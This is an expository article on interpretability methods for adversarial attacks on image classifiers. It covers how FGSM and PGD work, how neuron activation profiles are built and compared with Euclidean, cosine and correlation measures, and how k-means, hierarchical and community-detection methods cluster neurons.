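# Grouping neurons by activation profile to interpret how adversarial attacks change networks

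## What happens inside a network under attack, and why study groups of neurons?

Grouping neurons by activation profile is a method for studying what an adversarial attack does inside a neural network. An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. Researchers record how each neuron responds to many inputs, group neurons that respond similarly, and compare how the groups respond to clean (unaltered) inputs and their attacked versions. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

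### Layers, neurons and activations

An image classifier takes the pixels of an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It works in layers, each computing on the output of earlier ones. A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is the number, or map of numbers, it outputs for one input.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional. In a convolutional layer, a filter (a small grid of weights) slides across the layer's input and produces a map of how strongly each position matches the filter's pattern. This map is called a channel or feature map, and papers usually count each channel as one neuron. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026), a study of spiking networks (whose neurons emit all-or-nothing pulses), instead counts every position in every channel as a neuron, which gives 8,192 neurons in each of the last four convolutional layers. Neuron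 counts are therefore hard to compare across papers.

*Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical case, a network whose last convolutional layer has 512 channels, each a 14 by 14 map of numbers. A pooling step reduces each map to one number. A final layer computes ten class scores, each a weighted sum of those 512 numbers, and a normalisation step turns the scores into probabilities. An attack can therefore change the predicted class only by changing some of the 512 numbers.

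Researchers also have to decide how to summarise a channel's activation map. Das, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Bluff*, keep only the largest value, reasoning that it measures how strongly the neuron detects its feature anywhere in the image. Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, keep the whole map, flattened into a long list. The choice matters under attack because a neuron's strongest response could move from a cat's face to the background and stay equally strong, which would change the flattened map but not the maximum.

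### How an attack works

Write $f(x) = [p_1, \dots, p_c]$ for the probabilities that the classifier gives to its $c$ classes on image $x$, and $y$ for the true class. Suppose the classifier is right about $x$, so that $p_y$ is the largest. An adversarial example is an image $x + \delta$ for which

$$\arg\max_i f_i(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon .$$

The perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes to the pixel values. The budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size, as measured by the norm $\|\cdot\|$. Under the max norm, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the size is the largest change to any single value, so a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value change by at most 8 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a specific wrong class $t$ that the attacker chose.

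Such small changes can have large effects because they add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, considered a single neuron that computes a weighted sum $w^\top x$ of its inputs. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the sum by $w^\top \delta$. If each input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of the weights. The shift therefore grows with $n$, even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. For example, if a neuron reads all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour image and every weight has magnitude 0.01, this perturbation with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ shifts the sum by about 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.017.

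The same reasoning, applied to the whole network, gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. $\theta$ is the network's trained weights, which the attack does not change, and $x$ and $y$ are again the image and its true class. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises, and computing it takes one backward pass through the network. The function $\operatorname{sign}$ reduces each of these rates to its direction, $+1$ or $-1$, and multiplying by $\varepsilon$ moves every pixel value by the full budget. In the 2014 experiments, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, at a budget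 of 0.1 on preprocessed pixels.

Goodfellow and colleagues took this success as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Later measurements count against that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced networks along straight lines through the input space. It found that a clean image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear regions, and that the network's function bends more often along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM still works as an attack, but the neurons in a deep network don't all shift in simple proportion to the perturbation, which is one reason to measure their responses instead of deriving them.

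Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with smaller moves:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

$x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\alpha$ is the step size. $S$ is the set of allowed perturbations, so $x + S$ is the set of images within the budget. If a step takes the image outside that set, the projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves it to the nearest point in the set; under the max norm, it does this by clipping each pixel value. $L$, $\theta$ and $y$ mean the same as before. Li and colleagues ran seven steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Their classifier, a ResNet18 (a common 18-layer design), correctly classified 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and the attack succeeded on all 8,200.

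Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from many random points around the same image. The final losses were nearly equal, but the perturbations lay about as far apart as random points within the budget, at angles close to 90 degrees. One image therefore has many different perturbations that are about equally damaging, and running PGD once per image finds only one of them. Researchers who do this would need to check whether the others change the same neurons.

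The effect on a network's activations can also depend on the type of attack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counted the active features in each layer of a ResNet18. Each feature was a direction in activation space learned by an auxiliary network, not a single neuron. In the last group of layers, the count was 1.02 times the clean-image count under FGSM and 2.8 times under PGD. *DeepProv* (2025), which represents each classification as a graph with neurons as nodes, likewise found that activation values and frequencies differed between clean and attacked inputs, and sometimes between attacks. A finding about attacked neurons based only on FGSM may therefore not hold for PGD.

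Defences have improved since 2017 but have not solved the problem. The main one is adversarial training, which puts attacked images into the training data. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) covers 98 robust CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. They average 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks, at a budget of 8/255. The most robust model reaches 75.28%, compared with 93.6% on clean images. AutoAttack can reduce accuracy more than PGD does. One robust ImageNet classifier in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored 42.3% under PGD and 38.8% under AutoAttack.

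### One matrix, two ways to group

Suppose a researcher runs $N$ images through a network and records the activations of the $D$ neurons in one layer. The result is a matrix $R$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, where $R_{ij}$ is the activation of neuron $j$ on image $i$. Each row contains all the neurons' responses to one image, and each column contains one neuron's responses to all the images, which is called the neuron's activation profile. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, use this matrix as the starting point for a family of comparison methods.

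Invented numbers make the difference plain:

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat A, clean | 9 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Cat B, clean | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog A, clean | 1 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Dog B, clean | 0 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| Cat A, attacked | 3 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

Comparing the rows shows which images the attacked cat has come to resemble. It lies at a distance of 11 from its own clean version and only about 2.4 from Dog A, so a method that groups inputs puts it with the dogs. To see which neurons changed, we can compare the columns. Neurons 1 and 2 rise and fall together over the four clean images, so they form a group. Under attack, the group's average on Cat A drops from 8.5 to 2.5, while neuron 3 rises from 1 to 8.

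Work on attacks uses both kinds of grouping, sometimes under the same name. Cantareira, Mello and Paulovich (2021), in *Explainable Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks Using Activation Profiles*, compare rows. They reduce each image's row to a single number per layer and draw the sequence as a line, so that readers can see the lines for a clean and an attacked image separate. Their "Activation Profile" is therefore an input trajectory, the path of one input through the layers, rather than a description of a neuron. *TopoAct* (2019) also grouped inputs, using the activation vectors of 300,000 images. Krug and colleagues compare columns. Their "Neuron Activation Profile" describes each neuron by its average response to each class, and they place neurons with similar profiles close together on a map.

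Li and colleagues do both in one system. When they plotted the attacked images by their rows of 512 activations, images with the same wrong label formed large clusters, which contained smaller clusters of images with the same true label. Attacked cat images that the classifier labels "dog" therefore have final-layer activations similar to those of dogs, but retain some trace of the original class. The plot does not identify the neurons that hold this trace, so finding them requires analyzing the columns.

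### Why group the neurons at all

The simplest reason to study neurons in groups is that there are so many of them. Ranking the neurons in a single layer by how much an attack changed them can produce a list of 512 entries, and the order of neurons within the layer doesn't help interpret it. Li and colleagues call inspecting hundreds of neurons one by one inefficient, and propose looking at one representative from each group of similar neurons. Grouping neurons predates its use in studying attacks. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) drew a large network as a diagram of neuron clusters and the connections between them.

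A ranked list can also separate neurons that behave alike. Li and colleagues rank neurons partly by activation multiplied by the weight that links the neuron to the predicted class, so two neurons that respond to the same part of an image can rank far apart because their weights differ. Grouping neurons by behaviour puts them together, and if an attack affects one, it makes sense to check the other next.

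A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and several neurons often respond to the same thing. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore hypothesise that a network cannot rely on one neuron to detect a visual feature, and processes features at the level of groups. If they are right, a change in one neuron is ambiguous because the attack could have added or removed any of the features it responds to, but the same change across a group that shares one feature is much less ambiguous.

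Whole-layer methods also avoid the long list, but many of them give the same score regardless of how the neurons are ordered. This makes sense for comparing two networks, but it means the score can't show which neurons changed. *Rare Events, Real Signals* argues for studying groups of neurons, a level between single neurons and whole layers.

Grouping neurons can hide the effects of an attack. If the attack raises the activations of half the neurons in a group and lowers those of the other half by the same amount, the group's average stays the same. Different ways of measuring similarity can also produce different groups from the same matrix.

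### What a study of groups has to establish

That activations change under attack is not much of a finding. Das and colleagues point out that a clean image and its attacked version start out nearly identical and end with different labels, so their activations must part somewhere in between. A successful attack guarantees some change. A study of groups has to say more than this, and three questions cover what it needs to answer:

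- Which groups change, and by more than random noise of the same size would change them?
- Where in the network do they change: in the early layers, which respond to edges and colours, or in the late ones, which respond to whole objects?
- Does the change matter to the output?

Neurons that become more active under attack do not necessarily cause the misclassification. In one example in *Bluff*, an attack makes a classifier label pandas as armadillos. Neurons that respond to brown birds, scales and bumps become more active, and Das and colleagues write that these pathways overwhelm the panda pathways and lead to the error. That may well be true, but they measure excitation as the difference between median activations on attacked and clean images, which does not show that the classifier would have answered "panda" without this increase. Li and colleagues point out that a highly active neuron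 can contribute almost nothing to the prediction when the weight connecting it to the class score is close to zero. To test whether a group of neurons causes the error, a researcher has to intervene, for example by switching the group off or restoring its clean activations, and see whether the prediction changes.

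## When do two neurons have similar activation profiles?

Whether two neurons count as similar depends on what their activation profiles record and on how a researcher compares the profiles.

### Building a profile

The simplest profile of a neuron is its column in the response matrix $R$, with one number per image. *Predicting the generalization gap in neural networks using topological data analysis* (Ballester, Arnal Clemente and colleagues, 2022) used these columns to estimate how much accuracy a classifier loses on new images. A column can have millions of entries when the training set is large. *Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) used a shorter profile that stores the neuron's average activation on each class, which gives ten numbers per neuron for a ten-class problem. The method assumes that neurons with similar activations have similar roles.

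Krug and colleagues start from the same averages. Let $G_k$ be the set of images in class $k$, and let $K$ be the number of classes. The average activation of neuron $j$ on class $k$ is

$$A_{kj} = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{i \in G_k} R_{ij}.$$

They then subtract the neuron's average over all the classes:

$$P_{kj} = A_{kj} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K} A_{lj}.$$

Stacking these values for all classes and neurons gives a matrix $P$ with $K$ rows, one for each class, and $D$ columns, one for each neuron in the layer. Krug and colleagues call this matrix the layer's Neuron Activation Profile. Column $j$ is the activation profile of neuron $j$.

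For example, a neuron might have an average activation of 6 on cats, 4 on dogs and 0 on each of eight other classes. Its average over the ten classes is 1, so its profile is 5 for cats, 3 for dogs and −1 for each of the others. A positive entry means the neuron responds more to that class than it does on average, and a negative entry means it responds less. Subtracting the average helps because some neurons are highly active for every class and would otherwise overshadow less active neurons that distinguish the classes better (Krug, 2024, *Neuroscience-Inspired Analysis and Visualization of Deep Neural Networks*).

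Krug considers two baselines for the subtraction, the average over all images and the average of the class averages, which the formula above uses. They differ when the classes have unequal sizes. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 8 on 90 cat images and 0 on 10 dog images. The average over all images is 7.2, which gives the profile (0.8, −7.2) and makes the neuron's main feature seem to be its inactivity on dogs. The average of the class averages is 4, which gives (4, −4). Krug uses the average of the class averages by default, although this gives a tiny class as much weight in the baseline as a large one.

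### Feature maps: flatten or pool?

Krug and colleagues keep a convolutional neuron's whole map. For each class, they average the neuron's maps position by position, subtract the average over all classes at each position, and unroll the result into a list of $w \times h$ numbers, where $w$ and $h$ are the map's width and height. They join the lists for all the classes to form the neuron's profile, so the matrix $P$ now has $w \cdot h \cdot K$ rows. With 14-by-14 maps and ten classes, each profile has 1,960 numbers.

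The alternative is to pool each map into one number before any averaging. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) gives the mean, the maximum and the norm as options. (The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared values.) Three invented maps with four positions each show what pooling loses:

| Map | Mean | Maximum | Norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
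| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

All three maps have the same mean. The two that aren't flat also have the same maximum and the same norm, both of which differ from the flat map's.

The mean also changes little when a strong response is confined to a small area. If an attack raises one position of a 14-by-14 map by 8, the mean rises by only 0.04. The maximum may reflect the change, but it ignores the rest of the map. Krug tried several kinds of pooling for colouring pictures of a layer's neurons. The maximum turned large parts of every picture red, the colour for high activity, whichever class the picture showed, so she settled on the mean. She was judging readability, though, and a pooling that makes a readable picture isn't necessarily the best one for detecting an attack.

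Flattening works only if the same position means roughly the same thing in every image. Krug tested this with handwritten digits, placing each 28-by-28 image at a random spot in an empty 56-by-56 frame. Averaging these images position by position gave no useful information about the digit classes. She then shifted each image so that the point with the most influence on the predicted class's score was at the centre. Many of the digit shapes reappeared in the averages, although the 9 remained unrecognisable and the 7 was a mixture of two alignments.

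This repair could distort comparisons between clean and attacked images. A successful attack changes the predicted class, so it may also change the most influential point. The procedure could centre a clean cat image on the cat's face and the attacked version on a patch of background. The two profiles would then differ partly because the images were shifted differently. Applying the clean image's shift to both versions would avoid this.

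### Four ways to measure similarity

Let $u$ and $v$ be the profiles of two neurons over the same $n$ images or classes, and let $\bar u$ and $\bar v$ be the averages of their entries. The Euclidean distance between the profiles is

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (u_i - v_i)^2}.$$

It is zero only when the two profiles are identical, so it ignores no difference between them. Cosine similarity is

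$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}.$$

It ignores scale: multiplying all of a neuron's responses by ten leaves it unchanged. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the two profiles after each has had its own average subtracted:

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(v_i - \bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (v_i - \bar v)^2}}.$$

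The correlation $r$ between two neurons' activations ignores scale and any constant offset, such as one neuron being 5 units more active on every image. The distance $1 - |r|$ also ignores direction, so it treats two neurons as equally close whether they always rise together or one always falls when the other rises.

Consider four neurons and their responses to two clean cat images and two clean dog images:

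| Neuron | Cat A | Cat B | Dog A | Dog B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Neurons a and b respond only to cats, and c responds only to dogs. Neuron d responds to one image of each animal, perhaps because both show grass. Comparing a with the other three gives:

| Pair | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation | $1 - \lvert r \rvert$ |
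| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a and b | 12.7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a and c | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| a and d | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Euclidean distance pairs the cat neuron a with d, which carries no information about the animal, and places the other cat neuron farthest from a. Cosine similarity pairs a with b. The distance $1 - |r|$ groups a, b and c and leaves out d.

Euclidean distance on raw activations can be a poor way to find neurons with the same role, because it depends on the scale of the activations. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. If we multiply its incoming weights and bias by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, its activations become ten times larger, but the network's outputs stay exactly the same. If neurons a and b differ only in this scaling, the Euclidean distance between their activations would be large even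 though they do the same job.

Scale can still matter in a study of attacks, because an attack that doubles a neuron's responses on every image leaves its cosine similarities and correlations with other neurons unchanged. A researcher can group neurons by correlation and separately measure how much the attack changes the size of their responses.

The choice between $r$ and $|r|$ depends on how the group will be used. If the aim is to find neurons that carry the same information, grouping a and c is reasonable, since each one's response can be calculated from the other's. But the average of a and c is 0.5 on all four images, so it can't be used to tell whether an image shows a cat or a dog. Anyone who groups with $1 - |r|$ and then averages has to flip the sign of the inverse neurons first, or keep them in a separate group.

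### Cosine or correlation?

Several authors borrow the term functional connectivity from neuroscience, where it means statistical dependence between the activity of brain regions, and apply it to neurons in a network. Many measure it with Pearson correlation. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) and *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* both use the absolute value of this correlation. *Functional Network* (2022) considers partial correlation, which measures how far two neurons vary together after removing the influence of all the others, but rejects it because it is hard to estimate for so many neurons.

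Pearson correlation measures only linear relationships. If one neuron responds (0, 1, 2) to three images and another responds (1, 0, 1), their correlation is zero, even though the first response determines the second. Mutual information, another measure that *Functional Network* lists, would detect this kind of dependence.

*Artificial Structure Function Search* (2026) acknowledges that Pearson correlation is the closest counterpart to its measure in neuroscience, but uses cosine similarity, citing its scale-invariance, robustness for non-negative activations and common use in related work. Pearson correlation is also scale-invariant, but unlike cosine similarity, it ignores a constant offset in a neuron's activations. Suppose one neuron responds (10, 10, 11, 11) to the four images and another responds (11, 11, 10, 10). Their correlation is −1, because one always rises where the other falls.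 Their cosine similarity is 0.995, because both are highly active throughout. For non-negative activations, cosine similarity cannot be negative, and a shared high baseline pushes it towards 1.

Krug illustrates the same effect with three invented classes described by two neurons. Before the baseline subtraction, the cosine distances between the classes (one minus the cosine similarity) are 0.004, 0.084 and 0.121. Afterwards they are between 1.29 and 1.69, while the Euclidean distances don't change.

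She adds that cosine distance on centred values equals correlation distance. This is true of neurons but not, in general, of classes. Each column of $P$ averages to zero because the subtraction removes the neuron's average over the classes, and cosine similarity equals Pearson correlation when both columns average to zero. The rows, which describe classes, need not average to zero. In Krug's example, each class has only two entries, so the correlation distance between two classes could only be 0 or 2, but the values range from 1.29 to 1.69.

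Two studies can therefore use the same measure but compare different things. Krug and colleagues use cosine similarity between neurons, but they apply it to centred profiles, so it amounts to Pearson correlation between class averages. The 2016 system also uses cosine similarity, to place similar neurons next to each other in its displays, but it leaves the baseline in the class averages. Unlike Krug and colleagues' method, it would therefore count two neurons as similar if their activations were high but varied in opposite directions across classes.

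Ballester and colleagues point out that the distance $1 - |r|$ violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. Suppose a fifth neuron responds (2, 1, 1, 0), the sum of a and d. Its correlation with each is about 0.71, so its distance from each is about 0.29. The direct distance between a and d is 1, but the route through the fifth neuron is only about 0.59. Ballester and colleagues give a variant, $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, that obeys the rule. It ranks pairs of neurons in the same order, so the choice matters only for grouping methods that use the distances themselves and not just their order. With either distance, a method that links each neuron to its nearest neighbour could put a and d in the same group, even though they are uncorrelated.

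### Constant and sparse neurons

Some neurons give the same output for every input in the set, so the denominator of $r$ is zero and the correlation is undefined. If that output is zero, cosine similarity is undefined too. Euclidean distance still works, but it is zero between any two neurons that always output zero, so it groups these neurons tightly even though they have nothing else in common. Li and colleagues used Euclidean distance to compare the image regions that neurons respond to. They found a cluster of 95 neurons that captured nothing from an image of a plane, and they set it aside.

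Ballester and colleagues discard constant neurons before computing correlations. This is harmless for their purpose, but it can be a mistake in a study of attacks. A neuron that is silent on every clean image but active on attacked ones is an emphasized neuron, the kind such a study is meant to find. Checking for variation across clean and attacked images together would keep these neurons.

Correlation can also make a nearly constant neuron look similar to one that varies widely. A neuron with responses (5.00, 5.01, 5.00, 5.01) has a correlation of 1 with a neuron with responses (0, 10, 0, 10). Correlation ignores the scale of each profile, so a change of 0.01 counts as much as a change of 10, even though the smaller change may be noise. Excluding neurons whose variance falls below a threshold removes most such cases, but the researcher has to choose the threshold.

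Sparse activations cause a related problem. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so a neuron may be active on only a few images. Suppose two neurons each respond to 10 images out of 1,000, always with an activation of 1, and never to the same image. Their correlation is −0.01, almost the same as for two unrelated neurons. Neurons a and c also never respond to the same image, but their correlation is −1 because each responds to half of the set. A correlation near zero therefore can't show whether two sparse neurons are unrelated or never active together.

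A high correlation between sparse neurons can also depend on a single image. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 100 on one image, and each has an activation of 1 on nine other images where the other neuron is inactive. Their cosine similarity is 0.999, and their correlation is about the same. Without the shared image, the cosine similarity is zero. Recomputing the similarities on random subsets of the images would expose such pairs.

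### Clean, attacked, joined or difference?

A study of attacks has two sets of responses for each neuron and must decide which of them go into the profile. Four more invented neurons show how much depends on this:

| Neuron | Clean cats | Clean dogs | Attacked cats | Attacked dogs | Change on cats | Change on dogs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | −4 | +4 |
| f | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
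| g | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | −1 | +2 |
| h | 9 | 0 | 5 | 4 | −4 | +4 |

Neuron e matches f on clean images, g on attacked images, and h in the change between the two. If each neuron's profile combines its clean and attacked responses into four numbers, e matches none of the other three neurons.

Profiles from clean inputs group neurons by their normal behavior. The attack doesn't affect these groups, so a researcher can fix them in advance and then check whether the neurons in each group still behave alike under attack. Here e and f stop behaving alike, because the attack changes e but not f. *Rare Events, Real Signals* follows this order, identifying groups on 10,000 training images before comparing clean and attacked test images. The weakness is that neurons that are silent on clean inputs have no usable profile, whatever the attack does to them.

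Profiles from attacked inputs can reveal neurons that the attack has made alike, such as e and g. Li and colleagues report such a case, in which neurons that responded to different parts of a clean image all responded to the same part of the attacked image. But these profiles don't show whether the neurons were similar before the attack, and the groups may not match any found on clean inputs.

Joining the clean and attacked profiles makes the test for similarity stricter, since two neurons must agree under both conditions. The result also depends on which average is subtracted as the baseline. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on clean cats and 1 on clean dogs, and the attack raises both by 2. Subtracting each condition's own average gives (2.5, −2.5) for both the clean and attacked images, so the profile no longer shows the rise. Subtracting a single average over both conditions preserves it,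 giving (1.5, −3.5) for the clean images and (3.5, −1.5) for the attacked ones.

Difference profiles group neurons by how the attack changed their activations, regardless of their normal role. For example, neurons e and h start from different levels but lose and gain the same amounts. Correlation is a poor measure for these profiles because it ignores any change that is equal across all classes. It also scales up the small differences that remain in neurons the attack barely affects, and these may be mostly noise. Averaging over each class can also hide changes. If the attack raises a neuron's activation by 4 on half of the cat images and lowers it by 4 on the other half, the entry for cats is zero. Keeping one difference per image avoids this.

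A neuron's difference profile also depends on whether the attacks succeeded. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), successful PGD attacks lowered the activations of neurons important to the true class and raised those of neurons important to the new, wrong class. When PGD failed to change the prediction, the activations of all neurons fell. A profile averaged over successes and failures would mix the two patterns in proportions that depend on the attack's success rate.

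### A profile belongs to a set of inputs

A neuron's activation profile depends on the images used to measure it, so the correlation between two neurons can change even when the network doesn't. Over all four images, neurons a and d have a correlation of zero. On Cat A and Dog B alone, both respond (1, 0), and their correlation is 1. On Cat B and Dog A alone, a responds (1, 0) and d responds (0, 1), and their correlation is −1.

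Averaging by class can also remove what makes a neuron distinctive. Neuron d averages 0.5 on both cats and dogs, so its class profile is constant and becomes all zeros after the baseline subtraction. If d detects grass, a classes-by-neurons matrix can't show it, but a matrix with one row per image can. Krug suggests choosing groups of inputs to fit the question instead of always using the classes. Here, the groups could be images with grass and images without it.

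The choice of classes also affects the baseline. The neuron that averages 6 on cats, 4 on dogs and 0 on eight other classes has a profile entry of 3 for dogs. If the study includes only cats and dogs, the baseline rises from 1 to 5, and the entry for dogs becomes −1. Krug recommends restricting the classes like this to bring out differences between similar ones. But a neuron with "negative" activation for dogs in one study may then have a positive value in another.

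Short profiles also make chance similarity more likely. If the profiles of unrelated neurons were independent draws from a normal distribution, their correlations over ten classes would have a standard deviation of about 0.33, and roughly one pair in a hundred would have a correlation above 0.76 or below −0.76. A layer with 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, so about 1,300 of them would have correlations that strong by chance. With 10,000 independent entries per profile, the standard deviation would be only 0.01.

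The number of images in each average also matters. For the digit 0 at the input layer, Krug compared averages over random subsets of the class with the average over the full class. When the digits were centred, she couldn't distinguish the full average from an average over about 1% of the class, or some 60 images. When the digits were placed at random positions, only the largest subset she tried, 56% of the class, came close. On speech recordings, classes of very different sizes needed a similar number of examples, so a fixed number per class is a better guide than a fixed percentage.

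Attacked images can be grouped by true class or by predicted class. Grouping by true class puts a cat that the network now labels "dog" with a cat that it labels "ship". Grouping by predicted class puts the first cat with attacked horses and birds that the network also labels "dog". Krug describes a finer division, with one group for every combination of true and predicted class. With ten classes, 90 of these combinations are errors. The 8,200 successful attacks in the study by Li and colleagues would provide an average of about 91 images for each kind of error, and rare errors would have far fewer.

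*Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve* (2020) groups attacked images by the class that the attack targets. It selects the neurons relevant to a class twice, once on clean images of that class and once on images from attacks that target it, and keeps the neurons selected both times. In one CIFAR-10 test, 20 to 40 neurons remained. On these neurons, the attacked images lay closer to the centre of the target class's clean images. Grouping the attacked images by their true class would have compared them with different clean images and might have selected different neurons.

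## How are neurons sorted into groups, and when is a grouping reliable?

A similarity measure gives one number for each pair of neurons. A clustering algorithm then groups the neurons using either these numbers or the activation profiles themselves. Algorithms differ in what the researcher has to choose in advance and in whether a neuron can belong to more than one group.

### K-means

K-means needs the number of groups, $k$, in advance. It starts from $k$ points called centres, often placed at random, and repeats two steps:

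1. Assign each neuron to the centre nearest to its profile.
2. Move each centre to the average of the profiles assigned to it.

It stops when the assignments no longer change. Let $u_j$ be the profile of neuron $j$, and let $c_1, \dots, c_k$ be the centres. The two steps reduce the average squared distance between a profile and its nearest centre:

$$J = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} \min_{1 \le g \le k} \|u_j - c_g\|^2 .$$

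*Clustering stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) points out that k-means doesn't necessarily find the lowest possible $J$. Suppose k-means is sorting four neurons into two groups, and their average activations on cats and dogs are (0, 0), (0, 2), (6, 0) and (6, 2). If the centres start at (3, 0) and (3, 2), the first step puts (0, 0) with (6, 0) and (0, 2) with (6, 2). The averages of these pairs are the starting centres, so k-means stops there with $J = 9$. Putting the two neurons that respond strongly to cats in one group and the other two in another gives $J = 1$. The usual remedy is to run k-means from many starting points and keep the result with the lowest $J$.

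K-means puts every neuron in exactly one group, even a neuron that resembles no other. It also uses Euclidean distance, so neurons with large activations influence the groups most unless the researcher rescales the profiles first.

*Towards Better Analysis of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* offers mean shift as an alternative for users who don't know how many groups to expect. Mean shift moves each profile step by step towards the area where nearby profiles are densest, and profiles that reach the same peak in density form a group. The user still has to choose how close profiles must be to count as nearby, which affects the number of groups.

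Users of that system can also correct the groups by hand. One expert moved a neuron that detected a colour patch from a group that mostly detected stripes to a group of colour-patch neurons. In a study of attacks, researchers would be safer making such corrections before looking at any attacked images, since otherwise they could fit the groups to the result they expect.

### Hierarchical clustering

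Hierarchical clustering lets the researcher choose the number of groups after the clustering has run. It starts with each neuron in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until only one is left. A tree diagram called a dendrogram records the merges, and the height of each join is the distance between the two groups that merged. Drawing a horizontal line across the diagram gives one group for each branch the line crosses.

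Suppose the distance $1 - r$ is 0.1 between neurons 1 and 2 and 0.2 between neurons 3 and 4. The four distances between a neuron in the first pair and a neuron in the second are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The algorithm joins neurons 1 and 2 at height 0.1, and neurons 3 and 4 at height 0.2. A cut at 0.15 gives three groups and a cut at 0.3 gives two.

The height of the last join depends on the linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two groups. The researcher chooses both the linkage and the measure of distance between neurons in advance. Single linkage takes the closest pair, which gives 0.5 here. Average linkage takes the mean of all four distances, 0.65, and complete linkage takes the farthest pair, 0.8. Single linkage can build long chains in which each neuron resembles the next but the two ends are unrelated. Ward's method merges the two groups that add the least to the squared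 distances within groups, which k-means is also used to reduce. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* (2015) used Ward's method to sort simulated biological neurons by the strengths of their connections.

Researchers have to choose where to cut the dendrogram. *Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) applied Ward's method within single neurons, to separate the different things each responds to. For one neuron, a cut at any height between about 16 and 28 gave two clusters, and a cut at 15 gave three. The wide range favors two, but a researcher interested in finer differences could reasonably choose three. After the cut, each neuron belongs to one group, and the algorithm can't undo a poor early merge.

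### Graphs and communities

Graph methods treat each neuron as a node and draw an edge between two neurons if they are similar enough. *Functional Network* builds its graph this way, by converting a matrix of correlations into ones and zeros. The next step is to find communities, which are sets of neurons with many edges among themselves and few to other neurons. The standard score for a division into communities is its modularity:

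$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij} - \frac{d_i d_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i, c_j).$$

$A_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins neurons $i$ and $j$ and 0 otherwise, $d_i$ is the number of edges at neuron $i$, and $m$ is the number of edges in the whole graph. The last factor, $\delta(c_i, c_j)$, is 1 if the two neurons are in the same community and 0 otherwise. The null model term, $d_i d_j / 2m$, is the number of edges expected between the two neurons if every neuron kept its number of edges but the edges were placed at random.

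In a graph of six neurons that form two triangles joined by one edge, treating each triangle as a community gives $Q = 0.36$, putting all six neurons in one community gives 0, and leaving each neuron on its own gives −0.17. $Q$ can be compared across divisions with different numbers of groups, so an algorithm that maximises it doesn't need that number in advance.

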